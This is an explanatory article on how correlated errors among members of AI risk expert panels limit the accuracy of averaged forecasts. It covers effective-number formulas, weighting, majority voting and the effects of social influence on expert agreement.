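# Panel size and correlated judgment among AI risk experts

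## What is an expert panel on AI risk, and why does independence matter?

An expert panel on AI risk is a group of people who answer the same questions about the dangers of artificial intelligence, so that researchers can combine or compare their answers. The members are mostly computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. The questions range from the cost of cybercrime in 2031 to the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. Outside the research report, people usually cite only the mean or median answer and the number of experts. A large panel makes that answer less reliable when its members tend to make the same mistakes than when their errors are independent.

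### Why researchers ask people

An actuary can check a flood risk model against flood records, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way because, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, such catastrophes have not occurred and records of near misses are poor. Nuclear engineers once faced a similar shortage of data. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, assigned each a probability, and combined these into a probability for the whole accident. This method works when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine may fail, which they can't do for a general-purpose AI system working in open-ended settings.

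Tests of AI systems fill part of the gap. But a good score on a test of hacking skill shows only that a system has the skill, not how often people will use it or how much damage will follow. So researchers also use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining experts' estimates, usually as probabilities or ranges. Analysts of nuclear safety and terrorism use it too. Jackson and colleagues think its use in AI is growing partly to compensate for weak tests, but they add that experts struggle to give informed judgments without some data to calibrate on. Weak tests therefore increase the demand for expert opinion and also make that opinion harder to check.

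### From many answers to one figure

The largest AI panel, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, had 2,778 respondents in 2023. It ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who receive a new batch of forecasting questions about once a month. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, members answer anonymously, see their peers' answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters made forecasts about long-term dangers to humanity, including AI, and tried to persuade one another.

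Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. LEAP includes 60 of them as a comparison group. Most superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a given year of a geopolitical tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The rest earned it through strong results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

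Some questions ask for the probability of an event. Others ask for a quantity, such as the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030, and the forecaster gives either one number or a low, a middle and a high value. In May and June 2026, the LEAP researchers asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08, 1 and 2 percent. In the Delphi study, members divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

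Aggregation combines all these answers into one. The simplest methods are the mean, which adds the answers and divides by their number, and the median, which takes the middle answer. The two can give very different results. In the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), each participant received one of three versions of a question on whether AI would wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. For one version, which 1,321 researchers answered, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A minority of very high answers pulls up the mean, while the median does not depend on how high those answers are. Murphy and colleagues mostly report medians, but use means where a forecaster's probabilities for several scenarios have to add up to 100 percent. Saeri and colleagues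 report means, and caution that these summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies of real events.

### Shared error and individual error

An expert's error is the estimate minus the true value. In an invented example, three experts forecast the percentage of work hours that AI will assist in some future year. They answer 20, 30 and 40, and the true figure turns out to be 50, so their errors are −30, −20 and −10. All three relied on the same report, which understated how fast offices were adopting AI and lowered each estimate by 20 points. That −20 is their shared error. The remaining −10, 0 and +10 are their individual errors, which may arise because one expert knows a slow-moving industry best and another a fast-moving one.

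Averaging the three forecasts gives 30. The individual errors have cancelled, and the shared 20 points are all still there, because the average of −20, −20 and −20 is −20. In symbols, if s is the shared error and uᵢ the individual error of expert i, then

error of the average = s + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n.

When the individual errors are unrelated and center on zero, the second term shrinks toward zero as n grows. The first term doesn't depend on n, so adding experts won't reduce it. Using a median won't help either, because an influence that lowers every answer by 20 also lowers the median by 20.

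Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models hiring committees, grant panels and similar bodies, and divides a judge's error more finely into four parts: one common to all judges, one common to judges on the same panel, one specific to the judge, and noise that changes from one occasion to the next. Averaging the panel's judgments reduces only the last two. A grant panel that grows from three members to twelve keeps almost all of its shared bias if the twelve had the same training. This is true whether the shared error is lasting or temporary, such as one caused by a misleading news story that everyone read that week. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) similarly states that the loss from correlation between experts stays constant as their number rises, while the loss from individual errors falls.

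Experts can share errors for reasons other than what they have read. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring among the limits of expert surveys, and any of these can push most answers in the same direction.

The usual statistical error bars do not show a mistake that all the experts share. Saeri and colleagues give a mean probability of 21.5 percent that dangerous AI capabilities will cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, with a 95 percent interval from 16.9 to 26.4 percent. They obtained the interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing many samples from the panel's own answers and recording how much the mean changes. The interval is a fair measure of how much the result depends on which experts took part. But a shared mistake is present in every redrawn sample, so it does not widen the interval.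 Adding more experts of the same kind would narrow the interval without reducing the mistake.

### Agreement on the truth and agreement in error

Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. To calculate it for two forecasters, one notes how far each of their answers to many questions is above or below that forecaster's average. One then multiplies the two differences for each question, averages the products, and divides that average by the product of the two forecasters' standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average). The result ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the two sets of answers rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they show no tendency to move together, and negative when one forecaster tends to go high where the other goes low.

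The same calculation works on forecasts or on their errors, but the results mean different things. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) illustrates the difference with jurors. If two jurors are competent, a "guilty" opinion from one makes a "guilty" opinion from the other more likely, because both respond to what the defendant did. A court should want this correlation, and Condorcet's jury theorem, the classical argument for trusting majorities, allows it. The theorem requires opinions to be independent only once the truth is fixed. If they are, and each juror is right more often than wrong, the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the jury grows.

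Dietrich and Spiekermann then suppose that sunshine makes every juror see the good in the defendant. The jurors' opinions are now correlated even among cases where the defendant is guilty, because on sunny days they let the guilty off together. Shared evidence can have the same effect. If the jurors have only the same fingerprints and witness reports to go on, misleading evidence misleads them all, and adding jurors does nothing to correct the error.

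The same holds for AI forecasts. Two panelists who both expect steep growth in AI's electricity use and slow growth in robot sales may agree because both have the facts right. Checking whether they also make the same errors requires comparing their forecasts with the outcomes, once those are known. Forecasts of catastrophe have no outcomes to compare against, so agreement alone can't show whether a panel is right or shares a mistake.

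Correlation measures only part of the error that experts share. It is calculated from how far each forecaster's errors are from their own average error, so it misses an error that is the same on every question. If two experts are always about 20 points too low and their errors are otherwise unrelated, their error correlation is zero, but the average of their forecasts is still about 20 points too low.

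### What the spread of forecasts contributes

A simple identity connects the accuracy of an average with the accuracy of the people in it:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the forecasts.

The spread here is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. The identity goes back to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), and *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) contains a short derivation. Each forecaster's error equals the error of the average plus that forecaster's distance from the average. Squaring both sides and taking the mean over all forecasters gives the identity. The cross term drops out because distances from an average sum to zero. The identity holds for any set of forecasts, independent or not.

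For the three experts above, with a true value of 50 and an average forecast of 30, the numbers are these:

| Forecast | Error | Squared error | Squared distance from 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −30 | 900 | 100 |
| 30 | −20 | 400 | 0 |
| 40 | −10 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean of the column: 30 | −20 | 466.7 | 66.7 |

The average misses by 20 points, so its squared error is 400, which equals 466.7 − 66.7. A typical member misses by about 21.6 points, the square root of 466.7, so averaging three answers reduces the error by only about 1.6 points. The improvement is small because all three err on the same side. If they had said 40, 50 and 60, the spread would still have been 66.7, but the average squared error would also have been 66.7, and the average would have been exactly right.

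*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to yes-or-no questions, where the truth is 0 or 1 and each forecast is a probability between them. On any single question, all errors fall on the same side of the truth, because no forecast can go below 0 or above 1. Researchers can therefore see whether forecasters' errors offset one another only by looking across many questions.

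The identity guarantees only that the squared error of the average is no greater than the mean squared error of the members, as *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses. The average may still be less accurate than many of them. In the example, the expert who said 40 was more accurate than the average, and the expert who said 30 was equally accurate. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) call a crowd wise if its combined judgment has a smaller expected squared error than that of a member picked at random. When they reanalyzed an experiment on sports betting, the crowd met this standard although its members were biased and its forecasts were not particularly accurate. They also found that combining judgments is almost always better than trying to pick the single best judge, even in a biased group. Averaging a panel's answers is therefore sensible, but there is doubt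 about how accurate a large panel's average can be said to be.

Murphy and colleagues defend aggregation by citing its record in prediction markets and political forecasting, and note that the usual account of crowd wisdom assumes independent and unbiased judgments. In those fields, regular results expose shared mistakes. A panel on AI catastrophe has no such check, and readers can easily mistake its size for one. If 300 experts replaced the three in the example, with a hundred saying 20, a hundred 30 and a hundred 40, the average would still be 30 and every figure in the bottom row of the table would be the same. A panel of 300 may hold far fewer than 300 independent viewpoints. The effective number of experts is the number of independent experts whose average would be as precise as the panel's, and it depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated.

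## How much does another expert add when errors are correlated?

The effective number of experts is calculated from the precision of their average. Each new expert reduces the error of the average by less than the one before, and when errors are positively correlated, a few experts can achieve most of the possible reduction.

### The variance of an average

Suppose n experts are equally accurate and each one's errors average zero over many questions. The variance of an expert's error, σ², is then the average squared error. If every pair of experts has the same error correlation ρ, the product of two experts' errors averages ρσ².

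The error of the panel's average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring the sum produces n² products. In n of them an error multiplies itself, and each of these averages σ². In the other n(n − 1), the errors of two different experts multiply each other, and each of these averages ρσ². Therefore

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n²

= σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

= σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

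Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, derive the formula this way for economic forecasters and point out that equal correlations arise when each error is the sum of an influence common to all forecasters and one specific to that forecaster. This is the split into shared and individual error, except that the shared error now changes from question to question. Averaging leaves the variance of the shared error, ρσ², unchanged and divides the variance of the individual errors, (1 − ρ)σ², by n.

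Adding one expert to a panel of n lowers the variance of the panel's average by σ²(1 − ρ)/[n(n + 1)]. The second expert removes (1 − ρ)/2 of a single expert's variance, and the twenty-first removes only (1 − ρ)/420. In the survey of US economic forecasters that Diebold and colleagues studied, five to ten representative forecasters gave most of the benefit.

Suppose a typical expert misses by 20 percentage points (σ = 20) and ρ is 0.2. The average of five experts then typically misses by 12.0 points, that of 20 experts by 9.8, and that of 300 by 9.0. Adding more experts can't reduce the typical miss below 8.9 points. If the errors were independent, the average of 300 experts would typically miss by only 1.2 points.

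### The effective number of experts

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The average of m independent experts has variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance of the correlated panel and solving for m gives

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

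As the number of experts on a panel (n) grows, the equivalent number of independent experts (m) approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between members' errors. If that correlation is 0.2, a panel of any size is no more precise than five independent experts.

| Error correlation | 5 experts | 20 experts | 300 experts | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 10 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5 |
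| ρ = 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

When the correlation between experts' errors (ρ) is 0.2, expanding a panel from 20 to 300 people adds the equivalent of less than one independent expert. A panel reaches 90% of its upper bound with 9(1 − ρ)/ρ members, which is 81 people at a correlation of 0.1, 36 at 0.2 and nine at 0.5. Clemen and Winkler described such upper bounds as "remarkably low".

Survey statisticians call the same expression Kish's design effect and use it to discount interviews with people who resemble one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to a panel of nine language models and finds that they provide two effective votes.

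### What the extra precision is worth

Precision matters to a decision maker only as far as it leads to better choices. Decision theorists therefore measure the value of information by how much better a person does, on average, with it than without it. No information can be worth more than perfect information, meaning the true answer. Clemen and Winkler found that when sources are dependent, the value of each further source can fall rapidly, and the total can level off considerably below the value of perfect information.

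In an invented example, a government must decide whether to require a safeguard on AI systems. Its uncertainty about the safeguard's net benefit follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve centered on zero. Each expert estimates the net benefit, with normal errors as large as the government's uncertainty. The government combines the estimates with what it already believed, and requires the safeguard if the expected net benefit is positive. A panel with effective number m is then worth √[m/(m + 1)] times as much as perfect information.

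One expert's advice is worth 71 percent as much to the government as perfect information. If experts' errors correlate at 0.5, five experts are worth 79 percent, 20 are worth 81 percent, and no number is worth more than 82 percent. If their errors were independent, five would be worth 91 percent and 20 would be worth 98 percent. Adding experts doesn't remove the error they share, which is sometimes large enough to make a harmful safeguard look beneficial or a beneficial one look harmful. In those cases, even a thousand experts would lead the government to the wrong choice.

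If knowing the true answer were worth $10 million, enlarging the panel with correlated errors from 20 to 300 experts would be worth about $63,000, or roughly $220 for each new expert. A government that assumed the errors were independent would value the same enlargement at over $200,000, even though it would think the panel of 20 was already nearly perfect.

### Hogarth's formula for validity

Hogarth had approached the problem earlier, in *A note on aggregating opinions* (1978), through the validity of experts' estimates. Validity is the correlation, over many questions, between the estimates and the true values. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, restate the formula. With v for the experts' mean validity and r for the mean correlation between their estimates,

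validity of the group average = v√n / √[1 + (n − 1)r].

If v and r are both 0.6, for example, the average of five experts has a validity of 0.73, that of 20 experts 0.76, and that of an unlimited number 0.77. Dividing both sides of the formula by v and squaring gives

(group validity / v)² = n / [1 + (n − 1)r],

which has the same form as Clemen and Winkler's effective number. Broomell and Budescu therefore treat the two formulas as essentially equivalent. They add that Ashton (1986) confirmed the main predictions of Hogarth's model even where some of its assumptions failed. Hogarth also drew advice from it about whom to add to a group.

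The algebra is the same, but r is the correlation between estimates and ρ is the correlation between errors. As with competent jurors, estimates can correlate even when errors do not. If each expert's estimate is the true value plus an independent error, and validity is 0.6, the estimates correlate at 0.6², or 0.36. Hogarth's formula then correctly implies that the validity of the average approaches 1 as the panel grows. The squared ratio has a ceiling of 1/0.36, about 2.8, but only because validity cannot exceed 1. By Clemen and Winkler's count, with ρ = 0, a panel of 300 such experts is equivalent to 300 independent experts.

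In a case like this, using the correlation between forecasts instead of the correlation between errors therefore underestimates the number of independent experts. This substitution is very tempting with AI panels because forecasts are available immediately, while errors can be measured only after the questions resolve.

### A geometric explanation

In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) explain Clemen and Winkler's result with geometry. They use Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two points are relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction. A gap of ten units counts as larger in a direction where the data hardly vary than in one where they vary by fifty.

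A graph can show two experts' estimates as a dot, with one expert's estimate on each axis. If the true value were one point higher and the errors stayed the same, both estimates would rise by one point and the dot would move along the diagonal. The experts' errors scatter the dots around the true value, in a round cloud if the errors are independent and equal in size, or in a cloud stretched along the diagonal if they are positively correlated. A change in the true value would also move the dot along the diagonal, so correlated errors make it hard to tell whether the truth is higher or both experts are too high.

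With n experts, the graph has n axes. A one-point rise in the truth moves the dot along the diagonal by a squared distance of n, and the variance of the cloud in that direction is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Dividing the squared distance by the variance gives the precision of the average, which equals the effective number of experts divided by σ². Each new expert lengthens the move but also stretches the cloud in the same direction, and when n is large the two effects nearly cancel.

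### Unequal experts and negative weights

Real experts differ in accuracy, and some pairs' errors are more correlated than others. Diebold and colleagues prove that the variance formula for a simple mean still holds exactly for the whole panel if σ² is the experts' mean variance and ρ is their mean covariance (the average product of two experts' errors) divided by that mean variance. For smaller groups drawn from the panel, the formula holds on average over all groups of a given size, but a particular group of five may do much better or worse than it predicts.

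Unequal correlations change which combination of experts is best. If experts are equally accurate and their errors are equally correlated, no weighted average beats the simple mean. Suppose instead that Anna, Ben and Carla are equally accurate, but Ben's and Carla's errors correlate at 0.2, while Anna's correlate at 0.7 with each of theirs, perhaps because she has relied on both of their main sources. The average of Ben and Carla has a variance of 0.60σ², equivalent to 1.7 independent experts. Adding Anna with equal weight makes the average less precise, even though she is as accurate as the other two, because the variance rises to 0.69σ², equivalent to 1.5 independent experts.

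The best weights here are 0.75 each for Ben and Carla and −0.5 for Anna, which reduce the variance to 0.55σ². Anna's weight is negative because she tends to make the same mistakes as Ben and Carla, but larger. When the average of Ben's and Carla's forecasts is ten points too high, Anna's is nearly twelve points too high on average. So if Anna's forecast is above their average, the truth is probably below it, and the best estimate is below their average by half the gap between that average and Anna's forecast.

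*Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) analyzes when a forecast should get a negative weight. With two unbiased forecasts, the less accurate one gets a negative weight when the correlation between their errors exceeds the smaller error standard deviation divided by the larger. Suppose the standard deviations are 20 and 10 points, the correlation is 0.9, and the less accurate expert says 30 while the other says 40. The best weight on the less accurate forecast is −0.57, and the combined forecast is about 45.7, which is outside the range of the two answers. A mean or median of the original answers cannot correct a shared error this way, because it always lies between the lowest and highest answers.

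The method can overstate how much a second expert adds. If the correlation in this example were 0.99, the best combination of the two forecasts would appear as precise as the average of 13 independent experts, each as good as the better of the two. At a correlation of exactly 1, the combination would appear to have no error. Morrison and Schmittlein warn that Clemen and Winkler's formula gives such "bizarre results" as the errors approach the point where one expert's error can be calculated exactly from the others'.

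Small mistakes in the inputs also cause large changes in the weights. Take two forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.95, one with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the other's is 11 points, its best weight is −0.38. If it is 9 points, the best weight is 1.45. A few resolved questions are not enough to distinguish 9 from 11. This is why forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. Radchenko and colleagues found that doing so makes the weights steadier, though zero is an arbitrary cutoff. When they tuned the cutoff to the data, they improved on equal weights by more than 10 percent for inflation in a survey of European forecasters. But a panel of 300 has 44,850 pairs of members, and AI panels have far too few resolved questions to estimate a separate correlation for each pair. The simple mean is the safer choice for now, even though correlated errors limit its accuracy.

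### Majority votes

The ceiling of 1/ρ applies to the precision of an average, and a majority vote can do better or worse than that ceiling implies. Suppose a very large committee votes on whether each of many AI systems is safe to release. Its members are right 80 percent of the time, but their accuracy depends on circumstances they share, such as the quality of the test reports. Once those circumstances are fixed, their errors are independent.

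In one version, accuracy is 90 percent on half of the systems and 70 percent on the rest. Members' errors then correlate at about 0.06, so the effective number of members cannot exceed 16. Yet the majority is almost always right, because most members vote correctly even with the poorer reports. In another version, accuracy is 82.5 percent on sixteen systems out of seventeen and 40 percent on the seventeenth. The average accuracy and error correlation are the same, but the majority is now wrong on about one system in seventeen, and adding members makes it more likely to be wrong on that system.

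*Odds Law* (2026) proves that adding voters drives a majority's error to zero if and only if shared circumstances cannot push the voters' accuracy below one half. In a common model where the shared influence follows a normal curve, accuracy sometimes falls below one half at any positive correlation, so some error remains however many voters are added. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a model of this type with correlations measured between language models from different developers. If each voter is right 80 percent of the time, an unlimited committee would be wrong in roughly 4 to 18 percent of votes, which is 21 to 90 percent of a single voter's error rate.

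Voters' accuracy and the correlation between pairs are not enough to determine how often the majority is right, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) traces through the literature on juries. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives an extreme case in which the majority is always correct, even though the minimum accuracy guaranteed by pairwise correlations falls to zero as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a jury theorem under which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible when their judgments have shared causes. Most AI risk panels estimate quantities or probabilities and report an average, so the ceiling on precision is more relevant to them than these results about majorities.

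### Skewed answers, constant bias and an unknown correlation

The variance formula does not require normal errors. Clemen and Winkler gave special attention to the normal case because it is tractable and often a reasonable approximation, and the government example above assumes normal errors. Answers about AI catastrophe are far from normally distributed, because a minority of them are very high, as in the 2023 survey. The variance of the mean then depends heavily on how many people with such answers happen to take part, and is of little use for estimating the chance of an error of a given size.

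AI panels also often report the median, to which the formula does not strictly apply. If the individual errors are normal, the median of a large panel leaves about 1.57 times as much individual error variance as the mean. Neither reduces the shared error, so the median is slightly less precise than the mean in a small panel and almost as precise in a panel of hundreds.

A constant bias does more damage. The calculation assumed that each expert's errors average zero. If everyone is also too low by b points on every question, the mean squared error of the average becomes

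b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

In the earlier example, with σ = 20 and ρ = 0.2, a bias of 10 points raises the typical miss of 300 experts from 9.0 to 13.5 points. Measured by squared error, the panel is then as accurate as 2.2 unbiased independent experts instead of 4.9. The error correlation does not reflect this bias.

A panel can even have different effective numbers for different parts of its error. Arbuzov considers twelve judges whose lasting biases correlate at 0.9 and whose random slips are independent. Averaging their answers reduces the biases only as much as it would for 1.1 independent judges, but it shrinks the slips to 0.29 of one judge's. The panel would therefore get nearly the same result if it repeated the exercise, and could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, also found that the effective number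 depends on the measure. Across three tasks, 32 language models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 independent human answers when measured by how closely they matched the spread of human opinion, and between 4.2 and 6.5 when measured by how varied their errors were.

Finally, the formula needs a value for ρ. For a large panel, the effective number of independent experts is close to 1/ρ, so doubling ρ nearly halves it. A panel of 300 is worth 18.8 independent experts if ρ is 0.05, 9.7 if it is 0.1 and 4.9 if it is 0.2. De Kluyver, Carraway and Pessemier (1985), in *Evaluating correlated outcomes and sources of new information*, found that different assumptions about correlation can lead to contradictory conclusions about the value of more information, and recommended stating those assumptions openly. Researchers can estimate ρ from resolved questions, but a value estimated from forecasts of next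 year's chip sales may not hold for forecasts of catastrophe, where ρ is itself a judgment about how likely the experts are to be wrong together.

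## Why do experts make the same errors, and how strongly?

The precision of a large panel depends mainly on how strongly its members' errors correlate. Psychologists have modeled the sources of this correlation, and it can be measured because engineers at Delft University of Technology have asked dozens of panels questions with known answers.

### Why experts with different sources still agree

Broomell and Budescu start from causes that Morris listed in 1986. Most experts in a field work from the same data, use similar methods because they had similar training, read the same public reports and discuss one another's views. Their model deals mainly with the data. It treats each expert as a judge who looks at several cues, meaning pieces of evidence such as medical tests or economic indicators, and takes a weighted average of them:

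estimate = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + noise.

The weights (w) are never negative and add up to 1. Every judge has access to every cue (c), and the noise stands for random slips. Suppose that every pair of cues has the same correlation, k, and that two judges are equally noisy and spread their weights equally unevenly. Their estimates then have the correlation

r = [k + (1 − k)A] / {[k + (1 − k)B](1 + δ)}.

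A is the sum of the products of the two judges' weights on each cue, and B is the sum of the squares of one judge's weights. The closer A is to B, the more alike the two judges weigh the evidence. δ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance the estimates would have without noise.

In an invented example, two forecasters estimate how much various industries will use AI in 2030 from two cues, the share of staff who use AI now and the share of job advertisements that mention it. One forecaster gives the staff figure a weight of 2/3 and the advertisements 1/3, and the other does the reverse. If neither makes random errors, their estimates correlate at 0.80 even when the cues are uncorrelated. The correlation between their estimates rises to 0.93 when the cues correlate at 0.5, and to 0.98 when the cues correlate at 0.8.

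Now suppose that one forecaster looks only at staff and the other only at advertisements. Then A is 0, B is 1, and r equals k. If the cues correlate at 0.8, the forecasters' estimates also correlate at 0.8, even though they share no source. Experts who read different reports are therefore not independent if those reports are correlated.

Correlated cues matter so much because when all the evidence points the same way, experts who average it with different weights still reach nearly the same answer. Broomell and Budescu compared how much r responds to small changes in the cue correlation and in the weights. The cue correlation had the larger effect over most of the range, and the difference grew with the number of cues. They also simulated thousands of experts, some of whom relied on a single cue while others spread their weights over all eight. The similarity between two experts' weights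 varied a good deal, but the correlation between their estimates varied much less.

More cues also raise the correlation in the model, because each judge's average then depends less on any one cue. Noise lowers the correlation; with δ at 0.25, for example, it cannot exceed 0.80, however similar two judges' evidence is. But noise adds individual error and does not reduce the shared error, so a panel of careless experts can have a low correlation without being more accurate.

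### A test on baseball experts

Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts, all of whom played in fantasy leagues, where people pick imaginary teams of real players. The experts rated the worth of 40 players from a few statistics, without seeing the players' names, so that nobody could draw on private knowledge. A few days later they rated a second set of 40, which included 20 players from the first session to show how consistent each expert was.

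The researchers divided the experts into four groups and gave each group different cues. They worked out from the ratings how each expert weighed the statistics and how noisy each expert's ratings were. They then put these figures into the model and compared its predictions with the observed correlations.

| Cues given to the group | Experts | Correlation between cues | Predicted correlation between experts | Observed correlation |
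|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four batting statistics, chosen to be more alike | 4 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Four batting statistics, chosen to be less alike | 5 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| All five batting statistics | 4 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Five pitching statistics | 3 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The model ranked the four groups correctly by agreement, and its predictions were off by at most 0.08. Agreement was highest in the group with the most correlated cues and lowest in the group with the least correlated. Cue correlation doesn't explain the order of the two middle groups, though. The experts with all five batting statistics agreed less than those with four dissimilar ones, even though they had more cues and those cues were more correlated. The model got this right only because it also included the experts' actual weights and noise. These were estimated from the same ratings used to measure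 agreement, so the test was easier than predicting agreement in advance. Each group also had only three to five people, so one unusual person could have changed a group's result in the table.

### Common habits of thought

The model assumes that judges are unbiased and that their errors are unrelated. Real experts can make the same error even when they share no evidence, because people tend to use the same mental shortcuts. In *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts*, Wilson and Farrow (2018) explain how three well-known shortcuts would produce shared errors.

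One mental shortcut is to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Plane crashes and natural disasters make the news, so people overestimate how many deaths they cause and underestimate deaths from common diseases. Two experts who both rely on memory this way will err in the same direction on the same questions.

People also judge by resemblance. When they read about a healthy adventurer who loves outdoor sports, they may think a paragliding accident is a more likely cause of death than cancer, although cancer kills far more people. Everyone who neglects the base rate (how often something happens in general) errs in the same direction.

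The third is anchoring, where a number that people have just considered pulls their answer toward it. If a questionnaire first asks whether British roads kill more or fewer than 10,000 people a year, and then asks how many they kill, the answers will tend to be too close to 10,000. The questionnaire creates this shared error, so it would affect even experts who had never met and had no training or reading in common, as long as they answered the same questions in the same order.

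Experts also have social reasons to give similar answers. Hartley and French (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, mention fear of being an outlier, conflicts of interest and worry about being held to account later. They consider asking experts which sources of knowledge they share, which would be simple to add to a questionnaire, but doubt it would work well because experts may not know why they think alike.

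### Seeing other people's numbers

Experts who start with different errors can come to share one by learning what the others think. In an experiment that Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues published in 2011, people saw others' estimates and could then revise their own. The estimates moved closer together, but the group's answer did not become more accurate. In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) describe how people move toward the most common values, so a crowd that was biased to begin with ends up more tightly clustered around the wrong answer. Its members may then mistake their agreement for accuracy.

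Individual members can still become more accurate. Their average squared error equals the squared error of their average answer plus the variance of their answers, so if the variance shrinks while the average stays the same, their average squared error falls by the same amount. Measurements of individual accuracy fit this. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016) reports that when groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds and saw one another's answers, the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8, on a scale from 0 to 100.

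This makes the error correlation harder to use as a measure of damage. Take the earlier panel of five experts, who each typically miss by 20 points, have an error correlation of 0.2, and are together worth 2.8 independent experts. Suppose they see one another's answers and each moves halfway toward the group's average. The average stays the same, so it still typically misses by 12 points. But each expert now typically misses by only 14.4 points, the error correlation has risen to 0.62, and the effective number has dropped to 1.4. The effective number fell because it measures the panel's accuracy relative to that of a single member, and the members have improved.

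The exchange mainly removes information about uncertainty. Before it, the spread of the five answers gave some idea of how much the experts' evidence differed. Afterward the spread is half as wide, so a reader who sees only the revised answers will be too confident in them.

### Hearing other people's reasons

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) found that contact between people can also make a crowd more accurate. In 2015, 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires each wrote down answers to eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds per question. They then formed groups of five and had a minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

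The researchers had complete data for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of just four groups' agreed answers, which came from 20 people, had 49 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 people's initial answers. Averaging the 1,400 initial answers had already removed nearly all the individual error, so the remaining error was mostly shared. The discussions reduced this shared error, making the groups' agreed answers less biased than the averages of their members' initial ones.

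Several other explanations for the gain fail. A second chance to think did not produce it, because on the four questions that nobody had discussed, the crowd's error fell by less than 3 percent between its first and second answers. The groups also did more than discard wild guesses. Their answers were more accurate than those the researchers calculated using each of seven simple rules, such as taking the group's median or following its most confident member. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 students in a laboratory, the students said that sharing arguments and reasoning together had contributed most to their agreed answers.

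The main difference between the two experiments is what people learned from one another. In the 2011 experiment they learned each other's estimates but not whether there were good reasons behind them, so the easiest response was to move toward the majority. In Buenos Aires people talked, so somebody who remembered how many floors a tower has could explain the calculation to four others. A sound argument can move a whole group toward the truth, even beyond the range of its members' initial answers.

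The Buenos Aires experiment also kept its groups apart. Answers converged within each group, as they had in 2011, but the groups' averages moved further from one another, so their remaining errors could offset each other. When Navajas and colleagues averaged revised answers from people in different groups, the error was 26 percent lower than when they averaged the same number of answers from fewer, complete groups. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of the entire auditorium's initial answers. A single discussion among all 5,180 people could not have produced this result, because everyone would have heard the same arguments.

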